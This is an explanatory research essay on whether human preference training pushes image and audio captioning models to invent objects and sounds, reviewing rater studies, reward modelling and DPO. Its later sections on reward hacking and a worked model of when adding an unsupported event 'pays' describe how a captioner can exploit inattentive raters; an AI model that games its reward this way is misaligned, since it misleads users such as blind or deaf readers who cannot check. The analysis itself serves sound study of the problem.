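# Fluency, human preference and invented objects and sounds in AI descriptions

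## The suspected link between natural wording and invented content

AI models can now describe pictures and sound recordings in ordinary language, tasks known as image captioning and audio captioning. People with impaired sight use such descriptions for pictures they cannot check themselves, and developers use them to train other models. Some of the descriptions include an object or a sound that is not there, which researchers call hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that put a bench into a picture without one. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "sound event hallucination" for the same fault in audio. One suspected cause is training. People like descriptions that read naturally, and developers train models towards what people like, so the training may reward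 natural wording more than accuracy.

Take a twenty-second recording of rain in which one car passes. Behind the rain there is also a faint noise that a listener cannot identify. Here are two descriptions of it:

- Caption A: "Rain is falling. A car passes. There is an unclear noise in the background."
- Caption B: "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a dog barks in the distance."

There was no dog.

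A caption is any text, from one sentence to several paragraphs, that describes an image or a recording. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text reads, whether or not it is true. Caption B is more fluent. Faithfulness is whether the recording supports everything in the caption. Caption A is faithful, but caption B is not, because the dog is an invented event (in a picture it would be an invented object). Coverage is the share of the recording's actual contents that the caption mentions. Caption A covers the rain, the car and the noise, while caption B leaves out the noise.

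*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the last two ideas as ratios. Coverage is $|I \cap C| / |I|$ and a graded form of faithfulness is $|I \cap C| / |C|$, where $I$ is the set of facts in the input and $C$ is the set of facts in the caption. Caption B contains three facts, two of them true, and the recording also holds three, so it scores two thirds on both. A bare "Rain is falling" would score 1 on faithfulness but one third on coverage. A low rate of invention can therefore mislead. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) points out that, for images, a model that mentions fewer objects can lower its rate without recognising what is in the picture any better. Nobody can list every fact in a recording, so measurements only approximate these ratios.

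The word "invented" describes the output without specifying its cause. *HalluAudio* (2026) likewise defines audio hallucination as a claim that the acoustic evidence does not support. Huang, Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs*, divide such errors into narrower classes. They would class the error as a wrong source if the model took the faint noise for a dog, and as a fabricated event if nothing in the recording resembled a bark. They have another class for content that comes from common sense or habits of language. A dog could easily belong there, since people expect to hear barking outdoors. Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, use barking as an example of a sound that fits the scene but is absent from it.

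Caption A avoids the problem by making few specific claims. Huang and colleagues steer models towards such wording, with phrases like "continuous background noise" in place of a definite source. The phrase is hard to get wrong, but it is little use to somebody who wants to know what made the noise.

### Three meanings of "natural-sounding"

People who call one caption more natural than another may mean that it has better grammar, a more confident tone or more detail. These properties can vary independently, and each relates differently to invented content.

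In its narrowest sense, fluency means correct grammar. *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treated incomplete and inconsistent sentences as fluency faults, which were common in machine captions at the time. An early model, presented in *Clotho* (Drossos, Lipping and Virtanen, 2019), described one clip as "birds are of chirping the chirping and various chirping". The sentence is ungrammatical, but the clip did contain birds. Correcting the grammar would add no new claim about the recording, so a preference for good grammar does not by itself lead a model to invent content.

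Assertiveness, or confidence of tone, is how firmly a text states its claims. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied it by giving text models instructions, hidden from the raters, to answer either cautiously or with authority. In the rain recording, "there may be a dog barking" and "a dog barks" name the same absent animal with different assertiveness, so tone can sway a rater without changing the number of invented events. But tone and invention are linked in the case of the faint noise, because a model has to name the noise to write about it confidently.

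A more detailed caption makes more claims that may be false, even if the writing style stays the same. The human captions in Clotho run from eight to twenty words, while Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, trained a model on audio-visual descriptions that average 1,125 words for a short video. If raters prefer the more detailed of two captions, their preference gives little information about whether they would forgive an error for the sake of good grammar.

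### How a describing model works

Most current describing models join an encoder to a language model through a small connector, a design that *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) treats as established. The encoder is a neural network that turns the input into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a model for text, images, audio and video, each vector stands for about 160 milliseconds of sound (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*), so the rain recording would become roughly 125 vectors. Pictures are processed similarly, and the small video captioner in *You Only Look Multiple Times* (Ben Abbes, Le and colleagues, 2026) turns the current frame into 64 vectors.

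The connector, often called a projector, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model has already learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. It receives the sound vectors with an instruction such as "Describe this audio" and produces the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the sound, the instruction and the caption so far.

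Suppose a model describing a recording has produced "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a". The next word depends on both the sound vectors and the language prior, which is the model's expectation of which words follow, learned from text and independent of the recording. If the sound is faint and the expectation is strong, the model may choose "dog" even if the recording contains no dog. This basic procedure has no later step that checks the finished sentence against the recording.

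### Imitation, then preference

Developers usually begin with an encoder and a language model that already work separately, and train them to work together. The classic next step is imitation. People write reference captions for many images or recordings, and training adjusts the model so that it gives each word of the reference a higher probability. In the notation of Tang and colleagues, training lowers the quantity

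$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_i$ is the $i$-th word of the reference and $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it. The formula contains no separate term for truth. Truth enters only through the reference: if an annotator wrote about a dog, the model learns to write about a dog, audible or not.

Much therefore depends on how people produce the references. For Clotho, five annotators described each clip from the audio alone. Other workers corrected or rephrased the captions, and three more scored every version from 1 to 4 for accuracy and separately for fluency. Drossos and colleagues ranked the versions by accuracy first and kept the best five.

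Preference training comes after imitation and requires less work from people, who only have to choose between descriptions. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) built an audio captioner this way in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*. Annotators listened to a clip and picked the better of two captions. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like a given caption for a clip. The reward model then scored new captions from the captioner, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring wording more probable. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the captioner directly, using pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

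The annotators in Hegde and colleagues' study gave a single answer that combined correctness and naturalness. A vote for caption B therefore does not show whether the annotator believed the dog was there, overlooked the mention of it, or noticed the error and liked the sentence anyway.

Training often doesn't follow the simple sequence of human captions, then human choices. Fluency can evidently enter through imitation too, with no human rater involved. Ben Abbes and colleagues trained their small captioner to imitate the captions of a much larger model. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team first trained specialist models and used their output to teach the main model. The team then trained the model to answer spoken questions as it answered the same questions in writing, because the written questions typically produced more fluent and better-reasoned text. The final reinforcement stage targets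 conversational faults, such as unintended switches between languages. A related model, the audio captioner in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), was specialised by training it to imitate detailed audio descriptions.

The suspicion concerns preferences in which smooth wording can outweigh an error, not preference training as a whole. Lee calls preference training the standard way to reduce invented objects in image description, and some of the methods he examines use rejected captions into which researchers have inserted false objects.

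### Four links, each of which can fail

The hypothesis is a chain of four claims.

1. Raters favour fluent captions even when the captions are wrong. Hosking and colleagues give a reason to expect this: annotators look for shortcuts, and grammar is quicker to judge than fact. To rule out the dog, a rater has to listen through the rain again, perhaps twice. The claim fails if raters do catch the dog and mind it more than they enjoy the sentence.

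2. The reward inherits the raters' taste. A reward model learns from which caption won, without the reason. If smooth captions win often enough despite their errors, smoothness earns a high score. Developers can break the link by including captions that lose because they are false. Hegde and colleagues added pairs in which one caption belonged to an unrelated clip, although such a mismatch is much cruder than a single plausible dog. Another remedy is to score the qualities apart. Ben Abbes and colleagues reward recall, precision and fluency as separate terms, while Tang and colleagues reward completeness and correctness with no term for fluency at all.

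3. Optimisation exploits the reward. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, including wording that scores well for a bad reason, which researchers call reward hacking. *CapRL++* (2026) describes a judge model whose taste for wordy captions left room for long, weakly grounded passages. But exploitation can take other forms, such as mere repetition, and developers also restrain it. Hegde and colleagues penalise excess length; Ben Abbes and colleagues penalise drift away from the model that imitation produced. Under enough restraint a biased reward may have little effect.

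4. The model then includes more absent things. This does not follow from the rest. "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past, with a faint noise behind it" is about as smooth as caption B and entirely faithful, and training for fluency could just as well arrive there. It could also arrive at captions that name fewer things, true and false alike. A fair test has to compare the same model before and after preference training, and to count coverage as well as inventions.

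The hypothesis is true only if every link holds. For example, raters may well choose caption B over caption A, but a captioner trained on their choices may still never add a dog.

### Rival explanations

Several other causes could explain the same dog in the same caption. The encoder or connector may lose part of the sound before it reaches the language model, a loss that *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) sets out to trace. The language prior may supply the dog because dogs, cars and rain often occur together in text. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues named language priors and misperception as leading suspected causes of invented objects in image captions. Longer captions contain more claims, and so more errors even at a constant error rate per claim. Reference captions may include things that are visible but inaudible if annotators watch the video while describing its soundtrack, as they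 did for the AudioCaps dataset. Finally, the measurement may be wrong, because a scorer will count a correct mention of a real sound as an invention if the reference omits it.

Comparing a model before and after preference training can help separate some of these explanations. Poor sound recognition, the language prior and faulty reference captions can all lead a model trained only by imitation to invent dogs. The fluency hypothesis predicts that invented dogs become more common once preference training begins. If they become more common only because the captions have grown longer, the cause is more likely to be a preference for detail than a preference for smooth wording.

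## How people judge the accuracy of fluent text

The first claim in the chain is that people favour a smoothly worded caption even when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied a more general form of this idea under the name "processing fluency", meaning how easily a person takes in information. Unlike the fluency of a caption, processing fluency describes the reader's experience rather than the text, and it can come from clear print or having met the same statement before, as well as from good grammar. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives a common explanation of why ease should affect belief. People learn over time that information they process easily tends to be true, so they treat ease as a sign of truth even when something irrelevant has produced it.

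### Experiments on easily read statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that stood out and some in colours that were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often than that. The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so ease of reading must have swayed some of the answers.

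*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports a small effect of colour contrast, with d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies with a d of 0.49 for repetition, the best-known way of making a statement easy to process. Other colour experiments it lists gave values from 0.51 to 1.65.

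More recent work has weakened the evidence that easy-to-read colours make statements more believable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on the experiment with the 0.51 result. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier, but participants were no more likely to believe those statements. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

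Hansen and Wänke (2010) tested the wording of statements, which is closer to the wording of a caption than colour is. They reported that people found a trivia statement more believable when it had a concrete verb, as in "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", than when the same (false) claim used "is by". With 46 participants, the effect was 0.48 on a version of d for experiments in which each person judges both kinds of statement. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with a translation of the original materials and advice from one of the original researchers. The effects were 0.08 among 246 students in classrooms and 0.11 among 220 people online, and neither was clearly different from zero.

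Even where ease affects belief, feedback can change the effect. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged obvious statements and learned after each answer whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in faint colours and the false ones in strong colours. Afterwards, participants judged difficult statements to be true more often when they appeared in faint colours, which reversed the usual pattern. Silva and colleagues found the link between repetition and judged truth harder to reverse in this way. A rater who trusts smooth prose might therefore unlearn the habit with feedback, although these experiments did not test grammar or style.

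In their position paper *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this psychology to people who rate AI-generated text. They expect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises a rater's score for a particular quality such as factual accuracy. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals measured the correctness of a language model's answers with rating scales that depend on a rater's impression. They cite the 1999 colour experiment as support, but it is weak evidence given the later failures to replicate it. Experiments in which people assess the output of real systems provide better evidence.

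### Fluent but wrong translations

Machine translation is a useful test case because a reader who does not know the original language can judge only how well the translation reads. Researchers in that field use "adequacy" to mean how accurately a translation conveys the original meaning, which roughly combines faithfulness and coverage. A translation can have either fluency or adequacy without the other.

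Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, compared how much clumsy and misleading translations damage trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages, supposedly all from one system. Everyone saw the same good translations for all but the fourth passage. For that one, 29 people saw another good translation, 28 saw a misleading one that read fairly well, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, read a human translation, and rated their trust again.

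The clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered as soon as the next good translation appeared. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significant compared with the control group. Martindale and Carpuat had expected people to resent being misled more than having to read bad English. Participants' trust in the misleading passage itself barely changed after they read the correct human translation, going from 3.00 to 3.11.

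This was a pilot study with one passage of each kind, and the result has more than one explanation. Participants may have noticed the wrong meaning and not minded, or they may have missed it, since Martindale and Carpuat checked that people had understood the machine translation but not the human one. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive participants answered a simple question about it wrongly. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a response to incomprehensible text, not to poor style. A caption such as "Rain is falling. A car passes." is plain but clear, and the experiment gives little reason to think that readers would trust it less for its style.

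*Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) examines what makes people believe a translation they cannot check. It defines believability as a reader's estimate, made without understanding the original, of how likely the translation is to match it. Sixty-three professional translators scored English machine translations of Arabic, Farsi and Korean versions of TED talks. They scored each passage for fluency and believability from the English alone, then saw the source and scored adequacy.

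Believability correlated at 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy (a correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall together exactly). Of the segments with above-average fluency, 93% were also above average in believability, compared with 10% of the less fluent segments. However, the translators scored fluency and believability in the same sitting, so one score may have influenced the other. Fluent translations also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69, so readers who trust fluent text will often be right.

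Annotators found about 22% of the inadequate translations believable, so believability is an imperfect guide to accuracy. In one example, a talk described how a film called *Sputnik* survived a fire because its negative was downtown. A translation system turned this into a statement that "putnik" was an interactive film, which the annotators found believable although it had lost the whole point. They tended to reject sentences that were grammatical but absurd, such as one in which a speaker's son is a vending machine. Believable errors therefore tend to be both well written and plausible.

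### Confident wording

By 2023, leading text models made so few grammatical errors that raters could rarely use grammar to choose between outputs. Hosking and colleagues found such errors in only about 1% of outputs, so they dropped fluency from their second experiment. Raters must choose between grammatical outputs on some other basis, and the researchers examined assertiveness as one possibility. Their experiments varied how confident and complex the text was but not how grammatical it was, so they don't test the effect of fluency, although they are sometimes taken as evidence about it.

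In the first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written mostly by language models. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it by far the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency with the request, which is the nearest equivalent of an invented event.

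The researchers had also included some texts that answered a different request, to check whether the crowdworkers were paying attention. The instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts. This fits the halo effect that Elangovan and colleagues describe, although it shows a bad impression making a text seem less accurate, whereas under the fluency hypothesis, a good impression would hide errors.

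The second experiment, which used the hidden instructions about tone, came closer to testing that. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The researchers collected 1,500 new outputs, and crowdworkers again looked for errors. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made, the researchers also carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group reported an error, excluding refusals.

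| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency with the request, crowdworkers | Inconsistency with the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers judged the authoritative texts the most accurate and the cautious ones the least. The researchers ranked the outputs in the opposite order, finding the fewest errors in the cautious texts, which also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. In the authoritative texts, the crowdworkers found factual errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

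The exact figures should be read with caution because the 300 outputs were split across five versions of the instructions. Each of the researchers' percentages is therefore based on about sixty texts, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is far too large for a few texts to explain. The crowdworkers had to pass attention checks and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they were not obviously careless. However, they earned £0.60 for checking two texts against the whole list of errors, which leaves little time for looking anything up.

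Assertiveness also correlated with higher ratings (0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confident wording makes a text seem better or a good text seems more confident. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects ratings, since outputs written to be assertive received slightly higher quality scores and those written to be cautious received the lowest. But a cautious tone also changes what a text contains, and a reader may reasonably mark down an answer that conveys less.

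"A dog barks in the distance" and "there is an unclear noise in the background" are both good English, but the first is a false description of the rain recording. If the crowdworkers' habits carry over to sound, raters would be less likely to suspect the false description than the other, less confident one.

### One false statement among several true ones

Caption B is mostly right, so a rater who must give it a single verdict may feel that it deserves to pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) investigated this tendency in document summaries in *Averaging Bias*. Researchers normally consider a summary unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. But most datasets contain only one human verdict per summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of its sentences are correct.

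Their test compares two ways of combining judgments about individual sentences. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the document supports sentence $i$ and 0 if it does not. For a summary of $n$ sentences, the strict rule gives

$$\min(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

and the lenient one gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Suppose a description of the rain recording has five sentences, and only the one about the dog is false. The minimum sentence score is 0 and the mean is 0.8. Over many summaries, people's verdicts should follow the minimum more closely if they apply the strict rule, and the mean more closely if they average.

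The datasets had no human judgments of single sentences, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models as judges. These judges make mistakes too. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a five-sentence summary, the minimum can fall from 1 to 0, but the mean falls by only 0.2. Unreliable judges could therefore make the mean look better than the minimum even if the annotators were strict. Zhang and colleagues proved that the comparison remains valid as long as a judge's error rate stays below a limit that depends on the dataset. They had 492 sentences from 100 summaries checked by hand. Depending on the dataset, the best judge disagreed with the human check on 10% to 14% of sentences and the worst on up to 29%, but every judge stayed below the limit.

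On two of the four datasets, the mean matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did for all five judges. With the most accurate judge, for example, the correlation on the largest dataset was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two datasets, the mean matched better for only three of the five judges. This mixed result does not show whether the annotators were averaging, since a simulation showed that the two correlations can be almost equal even when about half of the verdicts come from averaging.

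Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors more directly. They picked out summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful in the four datasets. An annotator then checked up to 25 of them from each dataset against the source documents. Of the 78 sentences that every judge had flagged, 61 were unsupported. Some of these contained invented content or confused one person with another, but others, especially in the largest dataset, were stray scraps of website text. A reader might well overlook or excuse such a scrap but be unwilling to excuse an invented object in a description.

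Strict but inattentive annotators would produce the same pattern as annotators who notice errors and forgive them, which is what the term "averaging" suggests. An annotator who rejects any summary in which she sees an error, but misses each false sentence half the time, would pass half of the summaries with one false sentence and an eighth of those with three. Her verdicts would depend on the number of errors, just as they would if she were averaging. The difference hardly matters for a model trained on such verdicts, because a description with one invented event would usually pass in both cases. But it matters a good deal to anyone trying to improve the verdicts, because an inattentive annotator needs more time or better tools, while a forgiving one needs different instructions.

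Captions are often a single sentence, and the invented event takes up only one clause. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the individual claims within sentences, using two more datasets in which people had judged each sentence. The mean again matched the human verdicts better, this time for every judge on both datasets.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend dividing a text into single facts and having raters check each one. Raters then don't have to average several facts into one score, and the style of the whole text influences them less. For caption B, that would mean asking separately about the rain, the car and the dog. A milder measure is to ask raters about errors before asking for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had just searched for errors gave quality scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores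 of people who had only rated quality.

### Raters and readers who cannot easily check

The rater studies so far all used text, and a rater can check a summary by searching the document for a name. Pictures are even easier to check because the whole image stays in view while the rater reads the caption. Raters do mark a caption down when they can see that an object it mentions is absent. A recording is harder to check because the rater may have to play it again for each doubt.

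Raters agree less when a judgment is harder to check. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement (maximum 1) was 0.94 on whether a text refused to answer, which is immediately obvious, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Looking for a dog in a photograph is more like the first task, while listening for one behind rain is more like the second. Raters should therefore miss errors about sound more often than errors about pictures. This is an inference from ratings of text, and only an experiment with recordings could confirm it.

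Some people cannot check at all. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent situation in translation in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, a follow-up to the 2018 pilot with a larger and more varied group. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read her messages in Spanish with an English machine translation, judged whether the translation seemed correct, and chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant. After each choice they learned whether it was right. Two of the four translations contained errors, and the type of error differed across three groups: awkward English that did not affect the choice, harmless errors of meaning, or errors of meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph. In one of the misleading translations, the woman had stepped on letters and signs, but "stepped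 on" was translated as "write", which pointed to a wall of handwritten notes instead of the decorated floor.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the wrong meanings, as the fluency hypothesis would predict. Visitors with no Spanish rated all the translations about equally, although other English speakers had noticed the awkwardness in an earlier check. This last result is surprising but also the least certain. Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, about twenty in each group, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

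The misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong photograph more often, but did not make them less confident. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they firmly believed them. Visitors who saw misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the system again than those who saw harmless errors (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale), and awkward English had a similar effect (2.81). In the 2018 pilot, a fluent error had barely reduced trust in the system. The results may differ because the museum visitors found out immediately that they had chosen wrongly, while the people in the pilot had to find the error themselves by comparing two texts.

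Blind people who read image captions seldom get such a correction. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues examined how they deal with this in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). They first observed and interviewed six blind or visually impaired people, who trusted the captions a lot. When a caption did not fit its post, these participants tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two rather than conclude that the caption was wrong.

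MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people, varying how the captions expressed confidence. Readers were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch when it stressed the chance of being wrong than when it stressed the chance of being right. Like the experiments with hidden instructions, this one tested the effect of assertiveness, and its participants were people whom captions are supposed to serve. The captioning systems of 2017 were far less capable than current ones, so the study cannot show how much blind users trust captions today, or how much they should.

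A deaf person reading a description of a sound is in a similar position, and may get even less help from the context. The blind participants could at least have become suspicious when a caption clashed with the text of a post. An invented sound that comes from the language prior usually fits its setting, because the model added it as a likely sound for that setting. A deaf reader who knows it is raining, and can perhaps see the wet road and the car, has no reason to doubt that a dog is barking out of sight.

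## How a rater's choice becomes a reward, and when inventing pays

A rater plays the rain recording, reads captions A and B, and picks B. The developers store the recording, both captions and the rater's choice, but not the rater's reasons. Preference training builds a reward from thousands of such records. Captioning shares its methods with text models, and a well-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 compared pairs.

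### From choices to scores

Developers need some assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt, is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every caption $y$ of an input $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

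where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Captions with equal scores each win half the time. A caption that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is often a copy of the language model in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the layer that predicts the next word. Training lowers the average of

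$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the stored pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This quantity is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose many raters compare captions A and B, and 60% choose B, which mentions a dog that isn't in the recording. The reward model's loss is lowest when B scores $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than A. This gap is the same whether the raters who chose B missed the error, noticed it but preferred B's wording or extra detail, or mistook a faint noise for a dog.

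A large dataset can partly separate the reasons behind raters' choices. If captions that describe events missing from the recording lose more often than equally fluent captions that don't, the reward model's scores can reflect the difference. But this requires many pairs in which the more fluent caption is the less accurate one, and a reward model that can detect from the recording that the event is missing.

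The raters' instructions matter too. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's contractors to prioritize helpfulness in the training comparisons when aims conflicted, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect estimate of their shared taste would often wrongly predict an individual contractor's choice.

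### From scores to a new captioner

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the captioner to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the captioner in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the captioner's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. A reward model is reliable only for captions similar to those it learned from, so without the penalty, training could find strange captions that score well by accident.

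Rafailov and colleagues use a known result about the best possible captioner under this objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by a small $\beta$ can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. For example, a starting model might produce caption A four times as often as caption B, while the reward model scores B 0.41 higher. If $\beta = 1$, the odds of B against A rise by half, and A still comes out nearly three times as often. If $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise 58-fold, and B comes out 14 times as often as A. More than nine captions in ten would then include the dog, although six raters in ten chose it. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly. Under the formula, a caption that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

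Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the score through the captioner's own probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the input and cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. Training can therefore lower

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

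directly on the stored pairs. Each update makes the winning caption more probable and the losing one less probable, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

If the rater chose caption B, the update reinforces the whole sentence, including the dog. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) call it the critical failure case when the preferred answer contains an invention and the rejected one is factual.

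### When adding a doubtful event pays

How often such pairs arise depends on how often raters catch an invention. The following illustration uses made-up numbers. A captioner has described the rain and the car, and could add "and a dog barks in the distance". The addition makes the caption more appealing by an amount $g$. The dog is really there with probability $p$. If it is not, a rater notices with probability $d$, and noticing costs the caption $c$. On average, adding the dog pays when

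$$g > (1-p)\,d\,c$$

Let $g = 0.3$, $c = 2$ and $p = 0.4$. The right-hand side is then $1.2d$, so adding the dog raises the caption's average score whenever $d$ is below 0.25. If inattentive raters catch one absent event in ten ($d = 0.1$), the average penalty is 0.12 and the caption gains 0.18. If alert raters catch eight in ten ($d = 0.8$), the penalty rises to 0.96 and the caption loses 0.66. If these amounts are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the caption with the dog would beat the same caption without it about 55% of the time among the inattentive raters and 37% among the alert ones.

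The raters' attention in effect determines how sure a captioner must be of a sound before naming it raises the average reward. With inattentive raters ($d = 0.1$), the average penalty for adding a dog never exceeds 0.2, so adding one raises the average reward even when nothing in the recording suggests a dog. With attentive raters ($d = 0.8$), it does so only if the dog is more than 81% likely to be there.

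Confident wording can change the result by lowering $d$. If raters catch an absent dog 40% of the time when the wording is neutral, adding the dog brings an average penalty of 0.48 and a net loss of 0.18. If firmer wording reduces the catch rate to 15%, the average penalty falls to 0.18 and the same addition brings a net gain of 0.12. Such a drop is plausible, given how few errors crowdworkers found in assertive texts in Hosking and colleagues' study.

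A hedge such as "perhaps a dog barking" should incur a smaller penalty when a rater catches it, but it may also be less appealing. The table compares the options, again using invented values and the same $p$. It assumes raters are equally likely to notice hedged and plain errors.

| Added words | Gain in appeal | Cost if caught | Net result at $d = 0.1$ | Net result at $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
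| "a dog barks" | 0.30 | 2.00 | +0.18 | −0.66 |
| "perhaps a dog barking", if raters tolerate hedges | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| "perhaps a dog barking", if raters dislike hedges | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If raters are alert and tolerate hedges, hedging is the best choice. If they dislike hedges, the captioner always does better to state the dog flatly or leave it out, depending on how alert the raters are. A dislike of hedging therefore leads to invented events only if the catch rate is also low.

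### How reward models score hedges and confidence

Evidence from text models suggests that hedging can lower a reply's reward. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that began in different ways. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and hedges scored −1.86.

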